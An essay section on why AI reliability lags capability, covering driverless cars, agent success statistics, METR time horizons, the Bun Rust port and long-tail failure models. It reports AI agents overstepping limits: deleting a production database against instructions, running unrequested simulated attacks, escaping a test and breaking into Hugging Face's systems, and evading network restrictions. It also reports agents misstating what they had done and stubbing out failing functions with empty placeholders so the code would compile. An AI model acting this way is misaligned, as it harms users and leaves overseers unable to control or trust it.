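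Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, saying that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar". He gave no failure rates, and neither did Dolgov when he discussed the research system EMMA. Waymo's failure to meet its safety bar with a pure end-to-end system also doesn't show that another company would fail.

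Both companies have a point about supervised miles, which are useful for training but weak evidence that the software can drive unsupervised. When a driver takes over near an overturned truck, Tesla gets an example of what a competent person does but doesn't learn what its software would have done two seconds later. Tesla also has to find the important moments among billions of ordinary miles and train on them without making other behaviour worse.

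Tesla's reliance on cameras is also disputed, and many experts think cameras alone aren't reliable enough. NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla's driverless miles don't yet resolve the dispute, since only 113,000 of the 3.1 million were in rain.

The Austin service counts against the strongest version of Waymo's claim, because Tesla began with driver assistance and now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. But it got there by adopting much of Waymo's method, including restricted areas, remote staff and, at first, monitors. Even when owners can add their cars to the fleet, Tesla will have to adapt them to its operating areas. It hasn't yet demonstrated a car that can drive itself almost anywhere, which is the part of its plan that would set it apart.

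Each company also has money at stake. At the US price of $99 a month, 1.74 million FSD subscriptions would bring in about $2 billion a year, and part of Musk's 2025 pay award depends on reaching ten million subscriptions and a million robotaxis. Waymo has spent years on sensors, maps and driverless testing. If regulators adopted its view of what safety requires, newer rivals would have to spend heavily to catch up.

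## AI agents and AI-written software: capability against consistency

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's booking system. People usually measure a driverless car's reliability per mile, but they judge an agent by whether it finishes the whole task, and a long task gives it many chances to fail.

Suppose a job has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and any wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the job with probability pⁿ.

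| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Someone who asks a chatbot single questions might hardly notice its accuracy improve from 95% to 99%. In a 20-step job where every step must be right, the same improvement turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. But if the owner then gives it 100-step jobs, it usually fails again.

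The formula underestimates an agent's success rate when the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs a share *r* of them, the share of steps that leave a lasting error falls to (1 − p) × (1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes completes 90% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%. Programming suits agents partly because compilers catch many mistakes immediately and failing tests expose others.

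Other mistakes produce no warning, or the agent can't undo them. A booking system will normally accept a refund of the wrong amount. In 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to.

The formula's assumption that steps are independent is also usually wrong. An agent that misunderstands a request will get many steps wrong, so mistakes are concentrated in some jobs. For the same average success rate per step, the agent therefore completes more jobs without any mistake than the formula predicts.

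### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

The same agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Researchers describe repeated attempts with two very different statistics. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has a 90% chance on each try and the tries are independent, then for eight tries

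pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ = 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 43%.

The first figure is eight nines (99.999999%) and the second is about a quarter of a nine (roughly 43%). A programmer with a good test suite can let an agent try eight times and keep the version that passes, so pass@8 fairly describes how useful the agent is to her. An agent handling an airline passenger's refund request gets one attempt, and the airline needs it to handle the next seven passengers correctly too.

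The 43% figure also applies only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If an agent always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest, both statistics are 90%. That agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent completes a task in all k tries, in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25% in all eight tries. If it had a 61% chance of completing every task on each try, it would have completed only about 2% in all eight. GPT-4o was therefore inconsistent on many tasks, but it nearly always completed some and nearly always failed others.

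### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to separate how often agents fail from how they fail. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team released the paper in February 2026, then later corrected it and added newer models.

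They call the success rate "accuracy" and use "reliability" only for the pattern of failures. An agent can therefore have low accuracy and high reliability in their sense, if it fails at the same tasks every time, predicts those failures and does no damage. An engineer who measures reliability as a success rate, such as 99.9%, would call that agent unreliable.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and combining several pieces of information. The team also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and left out another 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

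For consistency of outcome, the team takes the share *p* of the five runs that succeeded and scores the task as

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times or fails five times, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. The team also compares the kinds of actions the agent took, their order, and how much time and money it used.

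Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives every agent's scores, on scales where 1 is best. These are the ranges for seven of the twelve measures:

| Dimension | Question | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs have the same outcome? | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency | Do they take the same actions in the same order? | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail? | 0.81 to 1.00 |
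| Robustness | How much survives rewording of the instructions? | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match the success rate? | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability | Is the agent more confident when it succeeds than when it fails? (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Safety | In what share of tasks does it break no rule? | 0.67 to 0.99 |

An outcome score of 0.87 means that between 14% and 20% of tasks had mixed results over the five runs, depending on how the runs split. At 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%. The scores slightly overstate the agents' consistency because each task was run only five times. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at a task, all five runs will sometimes agree by luck, so the task will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

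Most agents cope well when a server times out, but several do noticeably worse when a user rewords a request, such as by saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is odd because users are much more likely to vary their wording than to cause a server fault. The effect of rewording was larger on the GAIA benchmark, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a completely different search.

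Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not clearly better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. The most accurate agent in the table, at 80%, scores only 0.54 at identifying its errors, barely above guessing. Its confidence hardly indicates which fifth of its work is wrong, so its owner can't rely on it to choose what a person should check.

#### Did reliability really lag behind?

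The team's main finding is that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to do a task.

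The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents it ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The reliability range is narrower partly because the weakest agent already scored 0.69, which left little room to improve. The best reliability score is 58% of the way from the worst score to a perfect one, compared with 76% for accuracy. By this measure, reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

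The average also hides that about three quarters of the gap between the best and worst overall scores comes from predictability, which isn't fully separate from accuracy. The predictability score is based on the squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise its reliability score just by failing less often.

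A model can be consistent without being accurate. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the small 2024 model succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for consistency of outcome, because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. It also broke a rule in 64% of runs. The newest models break rules far less often, and their most common violations are wrong charges or refunds.

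The team has been open about reliability problems in its own study. The original formula gave a score of zero to every task whose five runs didn't all agree, so the range of 30% to 75% published in February was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The team also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test machine or on websites hosting copies, and it closed these routes before the final round. Both errors affect how much weight small differences between models deserve.

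The study has other limits. It used only 26 airline tasks, ran the agents in only one software framework per benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. Better tools around the same models could produce different results. The team hasn't tested Claude Opus 4.8 or the GPT-6 models, so its conclusion covers models up to the first half of 2026.

In a blog post on the first version of *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave reasons why they might be wrong. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, which is the assumption behind the march of nines. Accuracy could also become so high that the pattern of failures stops mattering. They put that point at three to five nines for unattended, high-stakes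 work, and doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it.

They also distinguish agents that help a person from agents that act alone. A coding assistant that succeeds nine times in ten can be very useful to a programmer who reviews its code. An agent that issues refunds unattended with the same success rate makes a wrong decision for one customer in ten.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

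The research organisation METR measures how an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each one. It then fits a curve to the model's results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both horizons refer to how long the work takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

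In November 2025, METR's original set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5 an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% chance, the task length fell to 27 minutes. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview on a larger set in early 2026, and the task lengths were at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%.

Before either model existed, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule connecting the two horizons. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however long it has been working. This is the formula pⁿ with very short steps. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and if *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

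2^(−t/T).

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 × T. The same rule applies to any success rate, so a 90% horizon should be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts | 80% horizon that METR measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
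| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

Ord's rule did better with earlier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The rule is too optimistic for the two later models, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. The measurements are very uncertain, and METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But even with the bottom of that interval, the rule gives an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than METR found.

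One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally risky. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 20 hours on the half of its tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the half that don't. Ord's assumption would hold for each half separately, but across all the tasks the agent would have a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The tasks that suit the agent lengthen its 50% horizon, while the others cause failures even when they are short.

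By Ord's rule, a model with the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 should complete four-minute tasks 99% of the time. If the success rate falls with task length as the 80% figure suggests, tasks would have to be much shorter for the model to reach 99%. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon directly. By the 3/p rule, it takes 300 successes in a row to support a failure rate below 1%, and METR's original set had only 170 tasks of all lengths. Running each task several times adds data, but ten passes on one task are weak evidence that the model will pass a different one.

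In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR also warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of those tasks are that long. In March 2026, it corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%.

This uncertainty makes it unclear whether the gap between the two horizons is closing. The longer horizon was eleven times the shorter one for Opus 4.5 and at least five times for Mythos Preview. If the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview is about 33 hours, the ratio hasn't changed.

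The 80% horizon rose almost sevenfold between the two models, within a few months. Some of that rise may come from the change of tasks, but most of it probably doesn't. This is stronger evidence of improvement than anything in the Princeton scores, though the two results are compatible. METR counts successes, so a more capable model gets a longer 80% horizon, whereas Princeton tries to remove the effect of capability from its scores. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended needs the failure rate to fall, whether through greater capability or greater consistency, and at the 80% horizon the agent still fails one task in five.

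### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents have already done work that would take people months, in cases where something could check each piece of it. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and its command-line program has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted to get rid of persistent bugs in which the program uses memory it has already released, or never releases memory it has finished using. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, which Zig leaves to the programmer to prevent.

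Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the procedure:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this down as a guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the new version and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers had no access to the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong.
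3. Up to 64 copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They then ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed on all six platforms.

The copies made some mistakes that no compiler would have caught. Early on, several kept undoing each other's work through the version control system. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that had errors. Sumner changed the instructions and ran the process again rather than repairing the results by hand.

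Eleven days after starting, he merged just over a million new lines into Bun's main code. Using the model cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

At that point Bun in Rust was feature-complete and passed about 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. Sumner writes that he was confident enough to commit to it but not yet to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of security review and began feeding random inputs around the clock to the parts of Bun that read files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes.

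The port introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has fixed. One came from a line that added a file to a list and checked that it had been added. Zig runs this kind of check in every version of the program, but the similar-looking Rust command is left out of the version that users receive. The file was never added in that version, so the feature worked for developers and broke for users. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Someone who reads only the new code and finds it sensible will miss both bugs.

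Anthropic put the port into its coding product, Claude Code, on 17 June, 34 days after the merge. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding a version number in his copy that Bun hadn't yet released. According to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed. On 8 July the first Rust version was still only a public preview, so by then the work after the demonstration had taken five times as long as the port.

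That is still two months, not years. The new version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, so it may have been more reliable even before its release. Sumner's count of new bugs includes only those already found, and if Bun resembles the IBM products that Adams studied, many of the others will take years of use to appear. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the work.

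Bun's experience may not generalise, mainly because its team already had a precise statement of what the program should do. The old version showed the right behaviour in every situation, and the tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions without changes. A team building a new product has neither an old version to copy nor tests written for one. A faulty translation was also harmless until someone installed it, so Claude could fail thousands of times without affecting users.

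### More code, but not many more releases

Across the software industry, AI has increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

It would be easy to conclude that most of the extra code is no good. But the same figures could arise if every line were perfect, because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes a share *c* of the total effort, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes. The effort per release falls to

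1 − c + c/2.8.

For releases to rise by 30%, this has to equal 1/1.3, or 0.77, which gives *c* = 0.36. So if programmers spent about a third of their effort writing code and the rest deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and talking to users, one would expect a 30% rise. The 180% is the top of a range, and with a smaller rise in activity, coding would need to be a larger share of the work to give the same result.

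Counts of lines or changes can also overstate an agent's progress. An agent may write 50 lines where a person would write 20, or make ten small changes where a person would make one.

Testing probably doesn't account for much of the difference, since agents can write tests and computers can run them cheaply. Review is a more likely explanation. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill and colleagues at METR (2026) asked open-source maintainers to judge AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. A change can pass every test and still break something the tests don't cover, or be so badly organised that the next programmer can't work with it.

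Accepting such code postpones some of the work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checkers, and the researchers found that these problems accounted for much of the later slowdown. The study covers older tools than programmers use now, so the effect may have become smaller.

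Weak demand could explain the flat downloads, because people don't need more apps just because apps have become cheaper to make. Downloads may also be flat because the new apps are too unreliable or too similar to existing ones to attract users, and download counts can't separate these explanations. Weak demand doesn't easily explain why some code is never released, unless developers realise halfway through that nobody wants the product.

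Review and the other work that people still do therefore seem the best explanation for the gap between code and releases. In that case, the gap would shrink if agents became reliable enough that people no longer had to read all the code agents write, or if companies chose to read less of it and accept more failures. Releases would rise either way, and the difference would show only once the failures appeared.

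### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had designed the model to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex with less human help. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

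Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation."

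Jain also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Training an agent to persist can cause both changes. A persistent agent that finds a database locked looks for another way in. Sometimes the user wants this, but sometimes the lock is there to keep the agent out. A benchmark that scores only task completion counts both cases as successes, so an agent can score higher on accuracy by overstepping its authority.

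The false reports are perhaps the more serious fault for anyone supervising such a model. A supervisor can't watch all of an agent's hundreds of steps, so they rely on its summary. If the summary may be wrong, they have to check the work themselves, which takes up much of the time the agent saved.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, had shown related behaviour in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. With some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, it carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests touched no real systems, but the results are evidence against assuming that each new model will respect limits better than the last, although the Princeton team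 had found that pattern in models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI published no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and no threshold it had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. The company was also under unusual pressure. In July its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and in September it had halted work with its most capable models after another agent got round its network restrictions. OpenAI might have made a different decision about the same test results in a quieter year.

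OpenAI held its new model back before any customer had used it, whereas Cruise grounded its cars only after one had dragged a woman along a street. OpenAI plans to investigate what made the new version worse and to keep refining the underlying model. It gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

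## Is the gap structural? The arguments tested

Karpathy says each additional nine of reliability takes the same work as the last, Dolgov says it takes ten times as much, and Google's reliability engineers say it may take a hundred times as much. A simple model shows what a system's failures would have to look like for each of them to be right. The model is only an illustration, because it leaves out much of what makes real engineering hard.

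### The price of a nine

Suppose a system fails for many separate reasons, and engineers repair the most frequent causes first. If each repair removes one cause without creating another, the failure rate is the total frequency of the causes that remain.

In the easiest case the frequencies fall geometrically, meaning that each cause is a fixed fraction *r* as frequent as the one before it. After *n* repairs the failure rate is rⁿ times what it was at the start, so a tenfold cut always takes

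ln(10) ÷ ln(1/r)

repairs. With r = 0.9 that is about 22 repairs, for the first nine and for the tenth. This is Karpathy's version.

The other case is a power law, in which the cause at place *i* in the ranking has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with *a* above 1. The failure rate after *n* repairs is then roughly proportional to n^(1−a), and each further nine multiplies the total number of repairs by

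10^(1/(a−1)).

The table assumes that the first nine takes 20 repairs.

| How the frequencies fall | One nine | Two nines | Three nines | Four nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometrically | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 20 | 63 | 200 | 632 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 20 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 20 million |

Dolgov's rule of thumb corresponds to a = 2 and Google's to a = 1.5. All three rules could therefore be right about different systems.

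Engineers also have to find the causes before they can repair them. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that remembers every situation it has met and fails at every new one. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, each situation's contribution to the error rate is its frequency times the chance that it hasn't come up yet. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent *a*, the error after *n* trials is roughly proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a). Each additional nine of reliability then takes about 32 times as much experience if a = 3, and 100 times as much if a = 2.

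With geometric frequencies, the error is still about 1/n, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times the experience. In this easiest case, the engineers need only 22 more repairs to reach the next nine, but the fleet has to drive ten times as far before they know which repairs to make.

Trained systems often follow a similar rule, in which error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −b. Each additional nine of reliability then takes 10^(1/b) times as much data, which is 10 times for b = 1, 100 times for b = 0.5 and 10,000 times for b = 0.25. But if the amount of data grows tenfold every year, each nine takes the same time, 1/b years, which is two years for b = 0.5.

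The two or three nines that Karpathy remembers from five years at Tesla are equally consistent with a geometric distribution and a team of constant size, or with a power law and a fast-growing fleet. In the second case, the steady pace of improvement would end when the fleet stopped growing.

### What the failure data show

In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) derives the same link between the distribution of situations and the shape of the curve, and notes that researchers had found it in debugging and repair work before anyone applied it to neural networks. He also shows that three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so we can't tell how a company's system learns from its failure curve alone.

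Counting the distinct causes of failure a fleet has encountered would better test whether their frequencies fall geometrically or follow a power law. If they fall geometrically with r = 0.9, every tenfold increase in mileage adds about 22 new causes. If they follow a power law with a = 2, the same increase multiplies the total by about 3.2. Driving companies don't publish such counts, and engineers would have to decide whether two cars that misread different rows of cones failed from one cause or two.

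Public data consist mostly of rates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalyses California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Miles per disengagement over the whole period | Change in disengagements per mile, each month | Time per nine at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12,000 | −2% (could be zero) | 9 years |
| Cruise | 8,300 | −7% | 2 years 8 months |
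| Pony AI | 4,400 | −14% | 1 year 4 months |
| Zoox | 1,700 | +1% (could be zero) | none |

Waymo had the best record and improved more slowly than Cruise or Pony AI, as expected if later nines are harder to reach. But Zoox had the worst record and didn't improve, which doesn't fit that pattern. The companies also changed their routes and fleets during those two years, so the table is weak evidence for any distribution.

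*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives a newer estimate for the whole American industry. It estimates that incidents with injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million driverless miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while yearly mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million. At that pace, a nine takes a little over four years. If the improvement followed a power law in yearly mileage, *b* would be about 0.47 and each nine would require roughly 140 times the yearly mileage.

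Two points can't establish a power law, however, and the mileage is interpolated from company announcements. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used California's mileage from 2020 to 2024 and found no statistically significant trend in incidents per mile.

Simulation gives cleaner curves. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes at Waymo on up to 5.6 million miles of human driving. They then had the models drive through 30-second simulated scenes. As the computing used for training increased, failures fell along a power law towards a constant level that more computing wouldn't reduce.

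A failure there could be a collision, or driving much more or less assertively than the human had. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that establishing such laws for related measures would take many more orders of magnitude of computing. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) is less encouraging. Its models matched recorded human paths more closely as the data grew, but their driving in simulation didn't keep improving.

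### Koopman's two cars

The best-known argument that the gap is structural comes from Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). He asked a NASA workshop to imagine a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. How much the tests help depends on how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
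| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds the car meets in a billion miles | all, about ten times each | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars are equally dangerous at the start. If engineers fix each kind of failure the first time they see it, the failure rate falls tenfold after about 230 million miles for the car with few kinds of failure, and after about 230 billion miles for the car with many.

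If failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution, ordinary testing achieves almost nothing. Waymo's record rules that out for the more common failures, because its distance between disengagements grew faster than its total mileage from 2015 to 2020. The record can't rule it out for fatal crashes, which are thousands of times rarer. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

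In the power-law model, iterative improvement never stops working, though it may become too expensive to continue. By that model, the essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* overstates the problem when it claims that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". Whether improvement becomes impossible or only too expensive hardly matters for a film recommender, because its owner can stop at 90% reliability.

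By 2026 Koopman was putting more weight on combinations of details. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The objects are the same, but the car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, and wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it. Twenty yes-or-no details of this kind make over a million combinations.

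He also defines an edge case as anything too scarce in the training data, however common it is on the road. Every mistake not caused by faulty equipment then counts as an edge case. This definition is useful to engineers, but it makes the claim that edge cases cause the remaining failures true whatever happens. The structural argument depends on causes that are rare in the world, because a company can collect more examples of common ones. Tech Brew (2026) notes that some of the robotaxis' publicised problems, such as those with school buses, involve fairly common situations.

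### A world that changes and repairs that don't last

Roads change after a car goes on sale. For example, a city may redesign its junctions, or people may start riding a new kind of scooter. These changes seem to set a minimum failure rate, and that minimum depends on the size of the fleet.

Suppose ten new causes of failure appear every month, and engineers fix each one across the whole fleet after its first failure. The fleet then has ten failures a month on average, whether it drives one million miles or a hundred million, so the larger fleet has a hundredth as many failures per mile. A growing operator could therefore keep gaining nines of reliability even as new causes appear, as long as one fix works for all its cars. The advantage shrinks if each new city brings its own causes, or if a fix takes 20 failures to get right.

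Repairs that damage something else are a bigger obstacle. In one version of Novikov's model, a learner that meets a situation it can't handle masters it with probability *w*. When it meets one it has already mastered, it loses the skill with probability *u*. Its error rate then settles at

u ÷ (w + u).

With w = 0.9 and u = 0.001, the error rate settles at 0.11% and further experience does not lower it, so reliability stays just short of 99.9%.

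Engineers can lower *u* by rerunning old cases before each release, but they can only rerun the cases they kept. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which a system that passes a fixed set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes even the case it targets. He cites the Austin school district that tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, and speculates that systems trained end to end are especially hard to correct. This is a serious possibility, since Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering construction zones after the company changed the software. A floor of this kind comes from a training method, though, and a better method could lower it.

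### Proof

The strongest structural argument is the amount of testing needed to prove reliability, because under the 3/p rule that amount depends only on the target failure rate, not on the engineers' skill. For a target of one critical accident per 100 million miles, Koopman proposed a billion miles of road tests, which he estimated as about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

*Five Nine Problems*, an essay by an engineer, argues that proving a solution correct is almost always harder than finding it. The engineer once wrote code that worked unless a 16-bit check number came out as zero, which happens once in 65,536 times. Colleagues who reviewed the code missed the fault, as did some random testing, and the code failed within an hour of real use.

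Focusing tests on dangerous situations can greatly reduce the testing needed to prove a system reliable. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the cars don't collide even if the one in front brakes hard, so nearly all random testing covers harmless cases.

Suppose a car follows dangerously close on one trip in 100,000, and the target is one crash in ten million trips. Random testing needs 30 million trips without a crash. If the engineers simulate only the dangerous trips, they need to show a crash rate below 1% on those, which takes 300 runs without a crash.

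The saving is a hundred-thousandfold, but it depends on knowing how often the dangerous trips occur, having a faithful simulator, and there being no danger outside those trips. The last condition fails if crashes have causes nobody has identified. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) used a learning program to search for crashes with a pedestrian. In most of the crashes it found, the pedestrian was in the middle of the road and the car was close and at full speed, which an engineer could have guessed.

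The burden of proof also delays a product only where somebody requires proof. Waymo carried passengers from the public for years before it had driven enough miles to support any conclusion about deaths. Regulators accepted other evidence, as they had for automatic landing.

### Does common sense now come free?

Patel raised the main objection in his 2025 interview with Karpathy. He suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into building reliable perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Language models, including those that handle images, now supply both from the start. Putting AI into a new kind of work might then be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

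Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed. He accepted that the models are more general, and said that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build because it isn't a by-product of something larger. But he thought the models were still fallible and had many gaps to fill, and he didn't expect "magical generalization completely out of the box".

They agreed more about cost. Patel pointed out that another copy of a model is far cheaper than another car, and that office work doesn't need answers in a fraction of a second. Karpathy granted that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", but added that software has far more surface area than driving, and that law, insurance and public reaction slow any technology. People have stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them, and he expects office AI to meet similar resistance.

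Speed and scale also make agents' mistakes more frequent. A coding agent that made a serious mistake as rarely as Patel's human driver, once in seven years' worth of human work, would finish that work in much less than seven years. If a company ran a thousand copies at human speed, together they would make a serious mistake every two and a half days on average.

Patel objects to the central assumption of the model at the start of this section, that every cause of failure needs its own repair. Novikov lists this assumption as a limit of his own model, which doesn't account for skills that carry over from one situation to another. If each new generation of an AI model instead halved the frequency of every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has seen, each added nine of reliability would take 3.3 generations, however long the tail of rare failures is.

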